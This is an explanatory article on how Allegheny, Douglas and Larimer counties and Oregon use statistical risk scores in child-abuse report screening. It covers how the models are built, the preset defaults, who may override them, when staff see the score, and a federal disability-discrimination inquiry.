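# Discretion in US child welfare screening algorithms in Allegheny, Douglas and Larimer counties and Oregon

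## How reports of child abuse are screened and what a risk score adds

Child welfare agencies in the United States receive reports of suspected abuse and neglect from teachers, police officers, doctors, relatives and neighbours, and decide which families to investigate. They either screen a report in, which means sending it for investigation, or screen it out, which means closing it without one. In federal fiscal year 2024, agencies received about 4.365 million reports and screened in 47.1 percent of them, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the government's annual figures.

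The people who make this choice often have only minutes to decide. They rely on what the caller said and the agency's records on the family. Some agencies also give them a risk score, a number that a statistical model computes from those records. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using one in August 2016. Douglas County, a wealthy outer suburb of Denver, followed in February 2019, and Larimer County, also in Colorado, tested a similar tool in a randomised trial from November 2020 to March 2022. Oregon used its own statewide tool until 2022. The Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand built all three county models. The models are very similar, but each county wrote different rules for using its score.

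### From the phone call to the decision

In an invented example, a school counsellor phones in a report about a nine-year-old boy who has come to class hungry and in the same dirty clothes for two weeks. He has a fourteen-year-old sister at home, and the agency has four earlier reports about the family on file. The counsellor is a mandated reporter, someone the law requires to report such suspicions. Mandated reporters make three-quarters of Larimer County's reports, according to *Better Together?*, a 2025 paper on the trial there by the economists Grimon and Mills.

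In Allegheny County, a call screener takes the report. According to a 2024 research summary from the county's Department of Human Services (DHS), the screener checks the details with the caller and against official records, adds anyone else who lives in the household, and looks up the names in the county's data warehouse. The screener then runs the tool, which returns a score from 1 to 20, and decides with an intake supervisor whether to investigate. The office makes more than 80 such decisions a day.

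In Colorado, a group makes the screening decision. A hotline worker records the report, and in most cases a RED ("Read, Evaluate, Direct") team reviews it the next weekday morning. State rules require these teams. In Douglas, each team has at least one supervisor and two caseworkers, chosen each day from about 30 front-line staff and 10 supervisors and managers (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019, *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*). The team's supervisor approves the decision, and a second supervisor must review any proposal to screen out a child under six. Each morning, Larimer runs three or four teams of about five people, who talk until they all agree.

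Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed recordings of 41 of these meetings in Douglas County, which covered 207 reports. The team spent about 12 minutes on a report on average, including roughly three on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and three on initial deliberation. The shortest discussion took one minute and the longest 40.

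In Oregon the counsellor's call would go to a central state hotline, where a screener decides whether to "assign" the report, the state's term for screening in, or to "close at screening".

Other people make the decisions after screening. If the agency screens the boy's report in, an investigator visits the home and talks to him, his mother and the counsellor. The investigator then decides whether the evidence supports the allegation, which is called substantiating it, and whether the agency should open a case and offer or impose services. In the worst cases the agency removes the child to foster care, which in Allegheny requires a judge's order. Removal is rare compared with investigation. Larimer screened in about 30 percent of the reports in its trial, and about 2 percent of the children entered foster care while the trial ran. None of the three counties gives the score to its investigators.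 The screening decision itself still matters a lot to the family. If the agency screens a report out, the parents often never learn that anyone called, although Larimer sends some of them a visitor or an offer of voluntary help.

### Which reports leave a choice

Pennsylvania law divides reports into two kinds. Child protective services (CPS) reports allege abuse or severe neglect, and the county must investigate them. General protective services (GPS) reports allege less serious problems, such as unsafe or unsanitary living conditions (Associated Press, 2017), and the county can choose whether to investigate or dismiss them. GPS reports made up 79 percent of Allegheny County's reports in 2017, according to the county DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

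Allegheny's tool informs decisions only on GPS reports, as the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, a critical audit of the tool, also notes. The report about the hungry boy would probably be a GPS report. If the counsellor had seen belt marks on his back, it would have been a CPS report, and even a low score could not have prevented an investigation.

Colorado law limits a team's discretion both to close a report and to investigate one. A team must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history with the agency and so would tend to score low. It should not investigate a report about a child with a long history and a high score if the caller describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect under state law. Grimon and Mills conclude that an agency that investigated the highest scores and closed the rest would break the law at both ends of the scale.

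Some Colorado reports never reach a team, including about 15 percent of those in Douglas in the year to April 2017. Some failed the legal conditions for an assessment, some concerned "youth in crisis" and went straight to a supervisor, and others needed an immediate response, usually because of an immediate threat, a serious injury or a child under five. The score could not have helped with the urgent reports, because Colorado's record system matches names overnight and the Douglas tool produces no score until the day after the call.

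### How the score is made

Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues describe in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) how they built the second version of Allegheny's model, which replaced the first at the end of 2018. They started with 82,211 records of reports made between April 2010 and July 2014, one for each child on each report. They kept the 45,801 in which the county had screened the child in and attached 451 variables to each, covering earlier reports, jail and juvenile probation records, use of mental health services, circumstances at birth and the current allegation. Then they marked which children the county had placed outside the home within two years.

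The model itself is a logistic regression. It multiplies each variable x by a weight b, adds the results up, and turns the sum into a probability of removal between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

The developers chose the weights by a method called LASSO, which fits the past records while penalising the total size of the weights, so most variables that add little get a weight of exactly zero. In Allegheny, 126 of the 451 variables kept a nonzero weight. The developers fitted the model on about 70 percent of the records and tested it on the rest. In random pairs of one child whom the county later removed and one whom it did not, the model ranked the removed child higher about 76 percent of the time. Random guessing would give 50 percent. Larimer's model, fitted to some 500,000 child records from across Colorado, performs about as well.

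Staff see a simplified version of this probability, a score from 1 to 20. The developers rank the records by probability and divide them into 20 groups of equal size, so a score of 20 means the top 5 percent. Because the score is a rank, equal steps in score don't mean equal steps in risk. In Larimer the chance of removal is below 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20, so risk rises far more from 15 to 20 than from 1 to 15. Even at 20, slightly more than half of the children are predicted to stay at home. The screens in both Colorado counties display these percentages, but the teams talked only about the score.

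A child's score also depends on which children they are ranked against. The Douglas developers set their 20 score groups using data from the whole Denver region. Douglas families are on average at lower risk than families elsewhere in the region, so each low score goes to more than one in 20 of the children scored there.

Each child gets a separate score, and the household is assigned the highest one. If a boy scores 19 and his sister 14, the report's score is 19. Larimer's screen lists all the children but shows the highest score most prominently. Using the highest score pushes report scores upward. Allegheny's scale is designed so that 15 percent of child records score 18 to 20, but 24 percent of its reports had a top score in that range and a child of 16 or younger, most likely because the highest score is used.

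The second version of Allegheny's model takes account of the current allegation, so the boy's hunger can affect the score. The Colorado models leave the allegation out, as Douglas trainers told staff, so his hunger enters only through the team's discussion. This difference matters for how far staff should defer to the scores, since a Colorado team that departs from the score because of what the counsellor saw is using information the model never had.

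Staff could already find almost everything else in the score by looking up the family's history. The developers argue that a score helps because people under time pressure do this badly. When Vaithianathan and colleagues scored old Douglas reports, they found that the county had screened in 46 percent of the children with a score of 1, of whom 0.3 percent entered foster care within two years. It had screened out more than 40 percent of the children with a score of 20. Judging past decisions by the model's own ranking is slightly circular, but that problem does not affect the finding that 27 percent of the screened-out children with a score of 20 were reported again and entered care within two years.

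### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The Allegheny model predicts whether a child will be removed from home, and none of these models predicts abuse itself, because agencies record removals but have no record of which children actually suffered maltreatment. The county's public web page, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score imprecisely as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".

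The other outcomes in the agency's files are worse targets for prediction. Allegheny's first version also predicted whether someone would report a screened-out child again. The developers dropped that outcome because custody disputes lead to repeated calls, and because the racial gap is wider in reporting than at any later step. Removal is harder to bring about than a report, and Grimon and Mills count it among the firmer signs of severe concern available to an agency.

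The model learns from past removals, which are the agency's own actions. If investigators judged some families more harshly in the past, those families lost more children, and the model learns to score similar families higher. Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that the Allegheny model may be predicting the system's response rather than danger to the child. The model was also trained only on reports that the county had screened in, so it learned nothing from the children whom nobody visited.

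To test whether the risk scores track harm to children, researchers linked them to records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital. The odds of a hospital encounter for injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk report as after other reports. The link was weaker for Black children (1.41) than for others (1.89). As a control, the researchers looked at cancer, which maltreatment does not cause, and found no clear association overall. Among children who were not Black, however, the odds of a cancer encounter were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk report, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The score may therefore partly reflect poor health or heavier use of the hospital.

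The Douglas developers tested their score against the most serious incidents in the state's files. About 27 percent of the severe, near-fatal and fatal cases involved a child who had scored 19 or 20 on a report more than 60 days earlier, compared with roughly 10 percent if the score were uninformative. This comparison slightly overstates the model's performance, because the developers used the highest score when a child had several earlier reports. The score does help predict serious harm, but nearly three-quarters of the cases involved a child with no such earlier score, so a low score is weak evidence that a child is safe.

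A screener with a perfect forecast of removal would still not know whether an investigation would help the family. The boy's family may score 19 because of old troubles that a visit now would not fix, while a visit might lead to help for a family that scores 9. Grimon and Mills distinguish the level of risk from the benefit of one more investigation, and the model estimates only the level of risk.

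### Five questions about any score

An agency that adopts a score still has to decide what its staff may do with it. Five questions cover most of the ground.

1. Who sees the score? It may go to a screener, a supervisor or a whole team, and the agency may or may not pass it on to the investigator.
2. When do they see it? A high number at the start can cut a discussion short. Shown at the end, it becomes a check on a decision that staff have already reached.
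3. Must they look? Larimer's teams could leave the score unopened, while Oregon's screeners had to consult theirs, which ran from 1 to 4.
4. Does any score preset a decision? Some agencies set a cutoff, a score at which their rules prescribe or suggest an answer. The strongest form is a default decision, which the software fills in beforehand and which stands unless an authorised person changes it.
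5. Who may overrule it? A decision that departs from a default is an override. An agency can leave overrides to the screener, reserve them for a supervisor, or ask for written reasons.

Suppose two agencies both have a score of 19 for the boy's household. In the first, the software has already marked the report for investigation, much as Allegheny's does for its highest scores. The screener has spoken to the counsellor, who now says that the mother has just come out of hospital and that an aunt moved in yesterday to cook and do the washing. The screener thinks the report can be closed, but a supervisor has to agree, change the entry and write down why. If the supervisor is too busy to do this, an investigator goes to the house.

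In the second agency, a team hears the same news about the aunt. Someone may or may not open the score. If they do, the team sees a 19, talks about the four old reports for a minute or two, and closes the case with the same short note it would write for any other family.

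## Allegheny County's preset decisions and who can override them

Allegheny County's software would preset the decision to "screen in" for the hungry nine-year-old's household, whose top score is 19. For most other reports, the software shows the screener a score and leaves the decision open. The county has twice changed the rules for which reports get a preset decision.

### The rules since 2016

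Allegheny County began using the tool on 1 August 2016. A report by its developers in Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) describes the first version, which gave each child two scores from 1 to 20. One ranked the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the other ranked the chance that the child would be reported again within two years if it did not. The screener saw the highest score for any child in the household, labelled low, medium, high or "mandatory screen-in".

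Only a foster care score of 18 or above triggered the mandatory label. A screener could therefore see a score of 20 with no preset decision if it came from the forecast of a new report and every child's foster care score was 17 or lower.

The county set the cutoff to catch as many families as possible in which abuse had killed or nearly killed a child. In past records, 24 percent of all reports would have reached the cutoff, as would 60 of the 123 reports tied to a death or near-death, about twice as many as chance would give. This evidence is weaker than it looks because most of those incidents happened before the report or within 50 days after it. Only 18 of the reports came more than 50 days before the incident, when an investigation might have made a difference. The developers used the incidents as a sign of a high-risk family and did not argue that the tool would have prevented them.

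The second version of the tool replaced the first on 29 November 2018, according to *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, two Stanford researchers the county hired to evaluate the tool. The new version no longer forecast new reports, so every score now ranked the chance of removal. A "high-risk protocol" replaced the mandatory label and covered scores of 18 and above, but only if the household included a child under 16. The county also added a "low-risk protocol", its first preset screen-out, for scores of 10 or below where every child was at least 12.

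On 23 July 2019 the county began using a re-estimated model with new weights and some new data, but kept the same cutoffs. A family's score could still cross a cutoff that day even if nothing in the family's life had changed. On 26 October 2019 the county extended the low-risk protocol to scores of 12 or below and lowered the minimum age from 12 to 7. From that day, the software preset the decision to screen out for a household with a score of 8 and one nine-year-old, a case previously left to staff to decide without a preset.

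| In force from | Preset screen-in | Preset screen-out | What the screener sees in these cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2016 | Foster care score of 18–20, children of any age | None | A score and a "mandatory screen-in" alert |
| 29 November 2018 | Score of 18–20 and a child under 16 | Score of 1–10 and all children 12 or over | The protocol's name, no number |
| 26 October 2019 | Score of 18–20 and a child under 16 | Score of 1–12 and all children 7 or over | The protocol's name, no number |

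The October 2019 rules have probably not changed. Allegheny County DHS described them as current in an April 2024 research summary, which appears to be the latest public account of them. On 31 October 2026, the county's public page still described the tool as in use but listed no cutoffs. The county could have changed the rules after April 2024 without announcing it.

### Three households

Under the April 2024 rules, a report gets the high-risk protocol when its score is 18 to 20 and at least one child younger than 16 lives in the household, and the software presets a screen-in. A report gets the low-risk protocol when its score is 1 to 12 and all the children are aged 7 or older, and the software presets a screen-out. In both cases the screener sees the name of the protocol instead of the score. For all other scored reports, the screener sees the score and there is no preset decision.

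In the first example, a household has a score of 19 and one child, aged 10. The screener enters the people named in the report, runs the tool and sees the words "high-risk protocol". The software has already set the report to screen in. The screen doesn't show whether the score was 18 or 20, which might matter to a screener considering asking for an override. An investigator visits unless the supervisor changes the decision.

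The second household also scores 19, but its only child is 16, so the screener sees the number 19 and decides with the supervisor whether to screen the report in or out. The first version would have preset a screen-in for the same foster care score. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince describe the current rule as covering children "age 16 or under", which would preset a screen-in for this report too. The county's own wording, which was "younger than 16" in 2024, is the safer guide. The message on the 2018 version's screen also read "Children Under Age 16 on Referral".

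If this teenager had a 12-year-old sister, his score of 19 and her age would together preset an investigation, even if she scored only 5. The rule requires a high score and a child under 16 in the same household, but the high score need not be that child's.

In the third household, the children are 5 and 9 and the score is 8, well inside the low-risk range. The five-year-old is too young for the low-risk protocol, so the screener sees the 8 and chooses whether to screen the report in. If the same family were reported again two years later with the same score, the software would preset the report to screen out.

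The software also sorts the scores it shows into three bands, labelling 1 to 9 low, 10 to 14 medium and 15 to 20 high. No rule is tied to these bands. The medium band overlaps with the low-risk protocol, which covers scores up to 12. If there is a five-year-old in the home, a score of 11 appears on the screen as medium risk and the decision is left open. If the youngest child is seven, the screen shows the words "low-risk protocol" instead of the 11, and the report is set to close. The overlap included a score of 10 from the start, and the widening of the protocol in October 2019 extended it to 11 and 12.

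Preset decisions covered about a third of the records that Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince studied. They counted 20,114 records of children in general protective services (GPS) reports, the less serious kind, from the year beginning in late October 2019, which included the first months of the pandemic. The high-risk protocol, which presets a screen-in, applied to 25 percent of the records, and the low-risk protocol, which presets a screen-out, applied to 9 percent. About 60 percent had a risk score but no preset decision.

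### Other rules that narrow the choice

The tool produces no score if the county's records hold nothing on anyone in the household beyond basic facts such as age, sex and address. Staff then decide as they did before 2016. About 10 percent of reports fell into this group in April 2017, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018). For all other reports, the screener and supervisor must run the tool before they can finalize the decision.

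A different rule applies to families that already have an open case or investigation, whatever their score. Before September 2017, the county usually screened out new reports on these families, and for nearly two years after that it gave them a reduced investigation. Since 1 July 2019, they have received a full investigation unless the new report essentially repeats an allegation the county has already handled. These families accounted for 15 percent of the children's records in the year Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince studied, so there is less room for discretion than there would be under the cutoffs alone.

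The county can also send a worker to see a family before making the screening decision, which is called a field screen. Until August 2016, staff had to do this before closing any GPS report that involved a child of 6 or younger, because most deaths and critical injuries from maltreatment occur at those ages. When the county introduced the tool, it lowered the age to 3 or younger. It kept the visit compulsory in a few other situations, such as home schooling, and let staff order one whenever they wanted more information. The third household's five-year-old would have made a visit compulsory under the old rule but does not under the new one.

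### Who may override, and what goes on record

Only supervisors can override the tool. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), screeners gather the facts, run the tool and recommend a decision, but only call-screening supervisors decide. County officials told the Associated Press that hotline workers can always override the tool, which is true of the office as a whole but not of a screener acting alone.

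Under the first version, a supervisor could override a "mandatory" screen-in at will, and the county documented and reviewed each case. Since November 2018, a supervisor who wants to close a high-risk report has had to change the preset decision and justify the change in writing. Under the low-risk protocol, a supervisor must override the preset decision to order an investigation, but the 2019 answers mention a written justification only for the high-risk protocol. If practice follows that text, dropping a preset investigation takes more paperwork than ordering one that wasn't preset. The April 2024 summary says that supervisors regularly override both defaults, but does not say what they must record.

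Nobody in the office can alter the score itself. A worker who thinks it is wrong can flag it through a feedback function in the software, but the report doesn't change the preset decision for that family.

"Mandatory" was therefore a poor name for the original rule. The developers' report says that screeners "would be required to accept" reports above the cutoff, but that supervisors may override this requirement at their discretion. By 2019 Allegheny County DHS was putting the word in quotation marks, with a footnote explaining that supervisors could overrule it. The department's summary of the first Stanford evaluation calls a screen-in flag "the default action" and says, in another footnote, that it does not oblige staff to investigate. Staff often used this discretion, and the county investigated only 61 percent of the reports labeled mandatory.

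Pennsylvania requires the investigation of a child protective services (CPS) report to begin within 24 hours, and a supervisor cannot close the report by writing a justification.

The preset decisions still matter because a supervisor needs more effort to close the report on the first of the three households than the report on the second, despite having the same legal authority over both.

A preset decision has no effect until someone runs the tool. In late 2017, when the office was short of staff and had more calls than usual, screeners began sorting new reports into three piles by how serious the allegation looked, before completing the usual checks. In effect, they were making a first decision before running the tool. A week or two later, some reports in the least serious pile turned out to have scores in the high-risk range. Frontline managers had not told the department about the piles,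 and it admits that it was lucky to notice. It then began to monitor how long each report waited, took on data-entry staff, and in 2019 pushed for screeners to process reports on the day they arrived.

### Why the county chose defaults

An analysis found that staff without the tool were screening out 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and screening in 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones, according to an older version of the county's page. The county wanted to correct this pattern. The department's stated aims are to miss fewer dangerous situations, spare families investigations that are unlikely to find anything, and make screeners more consistent in how they use the records.

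A binding cutoff would have served those aims more directly. The department said in 2019 that it chose defaults, which it called "nudges", because it worried that the score would otherwise have too much power over the decision. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince describe the 2018 protocols more firmly, as intended to standardize most decisions about the highest and lowest scores.

The two aims conflict, and in 2019 the department thought it had perhaps been too gentle. It wrote that the nudges had only minimally increased agreement with the model, and that it was considering a stronger approach for very high and very low scores. Within months it widened the low-risk protocol, which put more reports under a default but made the default no harder to override. The 2024 rules contain no binding cutoff.

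The age conditions were probably a response to the reports that screeners were closing despite the mandatory label. Many of these concerned older children whose long histories with the agency gave them high scores, although the new allegation did not look like abuse or neglect. The department suggested that such teenagers might need a different kind of help, from outside the child protection system. It did not conclude that the model was wrong about them, since the hospital records linked high scores to self-inflicted injuries as well as others. Exempting households with no child under 16 lets screeners choose whether to investigate or close the report, which allows for that help but does not provide it.

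The age floor for preset screen-outs looks more like caution. A seven-year-old is just past the ages at which the county once required a field screen. A wrongly low score can do more harm to a baby or toddler than to a teenager, because the youngest children suffer most of the fatal and critical injuries.

### The ethical review and access to the score

Before the launch, the county asked Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill of Berkeley to review the plan. Their analysis and the department's reply appear in an earlier collection, Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). In its reply, the department calls the reviewers independent, but the developers' own report lists both as members of the consortium that won the contract to build the tool. That does not make their arguments wrong, but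 it does make the review less independent than the department's description suggests.

Dare and Gambrill judged the tool ethically appropriate if the county followed their recommendations. They argued that any screening method makes errors, so the tool should be compared with the decisions staff were already making. They also thought errors at this stage did limited harm, because a high score leads to a visit where a professional can find out the family's actual situation. They contrasted this with predictive policing, where being stopped by the police can lead to being stopped again, with no prospect of help.

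The argument is stronger for the high-risk default than for the low-risk one, which did not exist when the argument was made. If a family's score is misleadingly high, an investigator can correct the mistake, though the family bears the strain of an investigation. If a misleadingly low score closes a report, no one investigates, and the error may stay hidden until someone calls again. A supervisor can prevent this only by noticing something in the allegation that the score does not reflect.

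The reviewers advised the county to give scores only to people who had suitable training and needed the scores to protect children. They warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and asked for training against it. They also wanted staff to understand that a high-risk rating does not show that a family has done anything wrong.

The department agreed and restricted the score to trained workers who directly needed it and who, it said, could already see the underlying records. Staff received three hours of training, in which they discussed sample reports and how much each score should influence the decision. The department's official policy was that the score was one additional piece of information and should never override a worker's clinical judgment. The mandatory screen-in also applied from the first day, and it is compatible with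 that policy only because a supervisor can override it.

The April 2024 summary states that neither the assigned investigator nor any other caseworker sees the score after the decision to investigate, so it cannot directly influence whether they find maltreatment, open a case or seek a child's removal. The courts have no access to it either, as the department stated in 2018. The reviewers' advice did not require the county to withhold the score from investigators, because the reviewers never mentioned them, and a trained investigator might well pass both of their tests. The county and the developers debated the question at length before deciding to withhold it, for reasons much like those for which Douglas County withholds the score until a team has decided.

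In 2019 the department called its restriction on who could see the score the right decision at the time, but complained that too many high-risk families still received no services after an investigation. It said it would explore giving the score to the manager who sets response times and assigns staff, or to investigators' supervisors. It also said it would explore using the score in place of the state's required risk assessment. The 2024 statement shows that investigators and caseworkers still did not receive the score, but does not mention managers.

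Field screeners are a partial exception to the practice of limiting the score to call-screening staff. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince report that the field-screening unit received training and access to the score in about 2018, but the department said in its 2019 answers that only call screeners and their supervisors had it, "with no exceptions". Field screeners visit families before the decision to investigate, so their access does not contradict the 2024 statement, but it means that a worker who has seen the score may meet the family. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also describe a "one caseworker" arrangement from 2016, in which the worker who screened a report in kept the case for investigation. If a field screener with access to the score ever kept a case in this way, that family's investigator would have had access to it too.

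### The Justice Department's interest

The county also cites the override when defending the tool against complaints of discrimination. In January 2023, Associated Press' *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) reported that federal civil rights lawyers were examining whether the tool could lead to discrimination against families with disabilities. The report relied on three anonymous sources. Two said that lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had urged them to file formal complaints, and the third described speaking with the same lawyers in November 2022 about how such tools are built. Several complaints followed in autumn 2022.

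One complainant, the Pittsburgh family lawyer Robin Frank, spoke publicly. Frank filed a complaint that October for a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. The news agency obtained a copy of the complaint, which questioned how the tool had assessed the family's risk.

The legal issue is whether a public agency may count a disability, or something closely tied to one, towards a family's risk score. The Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits discrimination based on disability. According to the Associated Press, the tool had at times used diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, and data on Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit paid to many disabled people. Robyn Powell and Sarah Lorr, legal scholars interviewed for ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, argue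 that the law explicitly forbids some of these criteria. Traci LaLiberte, a researcher on disability and child welfare at the University of Minnesota, objected that the tool scored parents on what they cannot change about themselves, when it should score them on how they behave.

The county replied that disability data, when included, helped predict removal, and that parents with disabilities may need additional support. It also said it had sometimes taken such data out. The second version dropped public benefits data and most behavioural health records, but the department gave technical reasons for this in 2019. It said the benefits data no longer matched the historical records behind the model, and some health records had changed too much over time. The version that scored a family, and the date it did so, could therefore matter a good deal to an individual complaint.

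County officials also stressed that staff make the decision and can overrule the tool. This addresses the complaint about disability less well than most other complaints. A supervisor can set aside a high score because of what a caller said, but would find it hard to discount a parent's diagnosis without knowing that it had raised the score. Screeners have told researchers that they don't know which data the tool uses or how it weighs them, and they don't see the score when a report falls under the high-risk protocol.

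It is unclear how far the federal inquiry went. In January 2023, a Justice Department spokesman declined to comment, the county said it had not heard from the department, and two of the tool's developers said they were unaware of any scrutiny. Another Associated Press story made a stronger claim, that the department "is investigating" whether the county's use of the tool discriminates against disabled people or other protected groups. No finding, lawsuit or settlement appears to have become public since, and the county was still using the tool in October 2026.

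## Douglas County's rule that the team decides before it sees the score

In Douglas County the software, called the Douglas County Decision Aide, never presets a decision. If the hungry boy lived there, a RED team would read the counsellor's report the next morning, look up the family's history and agree on whether to investigate. Only then would someone open the score. A 19 might lead the team to reconsider, but no rule would require it to change its decision. When Eiermann and colleagues recorded the teams at work, a score of 20 meant a 35 percent chance of removal within two years, and any score below 9 meant less than a 5 percent chance.

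### Why the county wanted a score

Douglas County had about 346,000 residents in 2018, nearly 3 percent more than a year earlier, and reports of maltreatment were rising too. In early 2017 Douglas asked the Centre for Social Data Analytics whether the county's records could help staff sort these reports. By August, Vaithianathan and colleagues had concluded that the records could help. The researchers had also found that staff were investigating many of the lowest-scoring children and screening out more than 40 percent of those with the top score.

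The county had historically screened out 30 to 40 percent of all reports, and children with the top score of 20 were no more likely than average to be investigated. This is more worrying than the result for the lowest-scoring children. Staff did investigate them less often than others, and the law probably required some of those visits. The developers also looked at children who already had a history with the agency and whose families came to its attention over a death or near-death. Of these children, 30 percent had scored 20 on at least one earlier report. Only 5 percent of the region's records get that score, although a child with several earlier reports had several chances of getting it.

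The county wanted the score to be one more piece of information and to disrupt its teams' way of working as little as possible. It relied on the ethical review written for Allegheny County and did not commission its own.

### Reports without a full score

The score is produced overnight, so staff cannot wait for it when a report is urgent. Reports about children under five usually are urgent, so the score has little influence on decisions about many of the youngest children.

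Eiermann and colleagues also found that the software ran once a day, at the close of business, and did not score reports that arrived after 5 pm, even the next day. The teams that reviewed those reports in the morning sometimes guessed what the score would have been.

A score can also be based on incomplete records. The system linked a person to old records only if the first name, last name, date of birth and social security number all matched. If the counsellor didn't know the mother's date of birth, the model might miss everything on file about her and give the boy too low a score. Vaithianathan and colleagues checked the matching on 8,117 people named in past reports. They judged it very good but suggested extra rules, which the county adopted. A team that has looked up the family by hand before opening the score is well placed to notice such a mistake.

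### Choosing when to show it

About three months before the launch, the developers asked caseworkers, supervisors and managers to act as a RED team. The group worked through recent Douglas reports that the developers had scored afterwards, including some where the county's real decision had disagreed with the score. For each report, the group made a decision, saw the score and discussed whether to change its answer. Then the developers told the group what the real team had done and what had happened to the family in the following months.

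Staff agreed strongly that the scores helped them look past the details of the allegation and think harder about the family's history. Several times, someone said they would have thought about a case differently without the score. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the people who built the tool ran the exercise and everyone in the room knew what it was for.

The county still had to choose between showing the score before the discussion and showing it at the end. Showing it first could save time and reduce confirmation bias. A team that hears a trivial-sounding allegation may form a view at once and then look for support in the old records. If the team saw a high score first, it would know to read those records carefully.

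The argument for showing the score last was that it might promote critical thinking. If the model ranks the family very differently, a team that has already decided must work out why. Some people also feared that a team shown a high score at the start would screen the report in without further thought. Confirmation bias is also a reason to show the score last, since a team that starts from a score of 19 can read the allegation just as selectively, looking for signs of danger.

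To decide when teams should see the score, the county ran a four-week trial before the formal evaluation began. Every report got a score, and teams received instructions each week on when to open it. At first they saw it before they discussed the allegation or the family's history. After one week the developers held a focus group to ask what it was like to know the score in advance and whether the display made sense. Starting sometime in the second week, teams had to review the history and the allegation and make a preliminary decision before opening the score. The county adopted this order at the end of the trial.

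Vaithianathan and colleagues give no counts of decisions or minutes from either phase, so the choice seems to have rested on staff feedback and the worry about automatic screen-ins. Counts would have been hard to interpret anyway, because all the teams saw the score first in the early weeks and last in the later ones, when they were also more used to the tool. Larimer County later chose a different order, in which teams open the score after hearing the allegation but before deliberating.

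Youth-in-Crisis reports are an exception to the rule. They go directly to a supervisor, who also receives the score. The developers mention no preliminary decision for these reports, so the supervisor may well see the score before forming a view, with no colleagues there to disagree.

### What the teams did with a late score

The recordings show that the teams largely followed the rule. Eiermann and colleagues describe caseworkers finishing their discussion, guessing the score aloud and then opening it. If the score matched their assessment, they said so and moved on to the next report. If it didn't, they usually looked for a reason the model was wrong.

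The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, the team had decided to close a physical abuse report that lacked important details. After the team saw the score of 16, a caseworker brought up the child's lacerations again, which might have come from scratching, though nobody had been able to rule out abuse. In the other, the team planned to close a sexual abuse report because the child already had another report open. After the team saw the score of 20, a caseworker said they were not comfortable, insisted that somebody talk to the family, and messaged the colleagues handling the open report to suggest merging the two.

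In both cases, the team went back to the facts after seeing the score and found its reason for acting there, as the county had hoped. But two changes is a small number, even though only some of the 207 recorded reports went to a team with access to the score. The county had worried that staff would follow a high score without thinking, but the recordings suggest a greater risk that teams will give the score too little weight. Five people who have already discussed a case and agreed may be unlikely to change their minds when they see the score. The teams may equally have had good reasons to keep to their decisions. The recordings can't show which explanation is right, because none of the recorded teams was supposed to see the score first.

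### What the score does not bind, and who checks

In a three-hour training session before the launch, trainers told staff that the tool would not require any particular response. A team could screen in a report with a low score and screen out one with a high score. The trainers also stressed that a score cannot show whether an allegation meets the legal threshold for opening a case.

Some checks limit this freedom. A second supervisor must review any decision to screen out a child under six, whatever the score. Vaithianathan and colleagues describe a plan for the intake manager and the administrator to share the review of reports that a team wants to close despite a high score. The plan for low-scoring reports that teams had screened in was only to review them occasionally afterward, for supervision and training. The developers do not state what counted as a high score for this purpose.

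Under the plan, a team that investigates a family with a score of 2 may hear about it months later, if at all, while a team that wants to close a report with a score of 19 can expect a manager to review the decision immediately. An advisory score can therefore put pressure on staff even without a formal cutoff. In one recorded discussion, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would overturn their screen-out at a secondary review "because of the score". That seems to have been rare, and most teams that disagreed with a score kept their decision.

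### Whether investigators should see the score

Before the launch, the county and the developers debated at length whether to give the investigator the score. Suppose the team first decides to close the report about the hungry boy, then sees the 19, reconsiders the four earlier reports and sends someone out. The investigator knows only that a child came to school in dirty clothes. He finds the boy fed and washed, wonders why anyone asked for a visit, and closes the case. If the team wanted to offer the family help before things got worse, the visit has failed. With the score, the investigator would at least know why he was sent.

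The argument against showing investigators the score was that it could interfere with their clinical judgment. An investigator who expects a high-risk family may see neglect in an untidy kitchen. Showing the score could also bias the model, which predicts removal, because investigators help decide which children the county removes. If a high score makes them more likely to recommend removal, the prediction becomes partly self-fulfilling, and the next version of the model is trained on the result.

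As a precaution, the county withheld the score from investigators "at this stage". It also said it would try not to assign an investigation to a caseworker who had sat on the team for the same report, but it did not guarantee this, because the teams draw on a small pool of front-line staff. Withholding the score leaves the original problem partly unsolved, though a team can reduce it by telling the investigator which part of the family's history caused concern.

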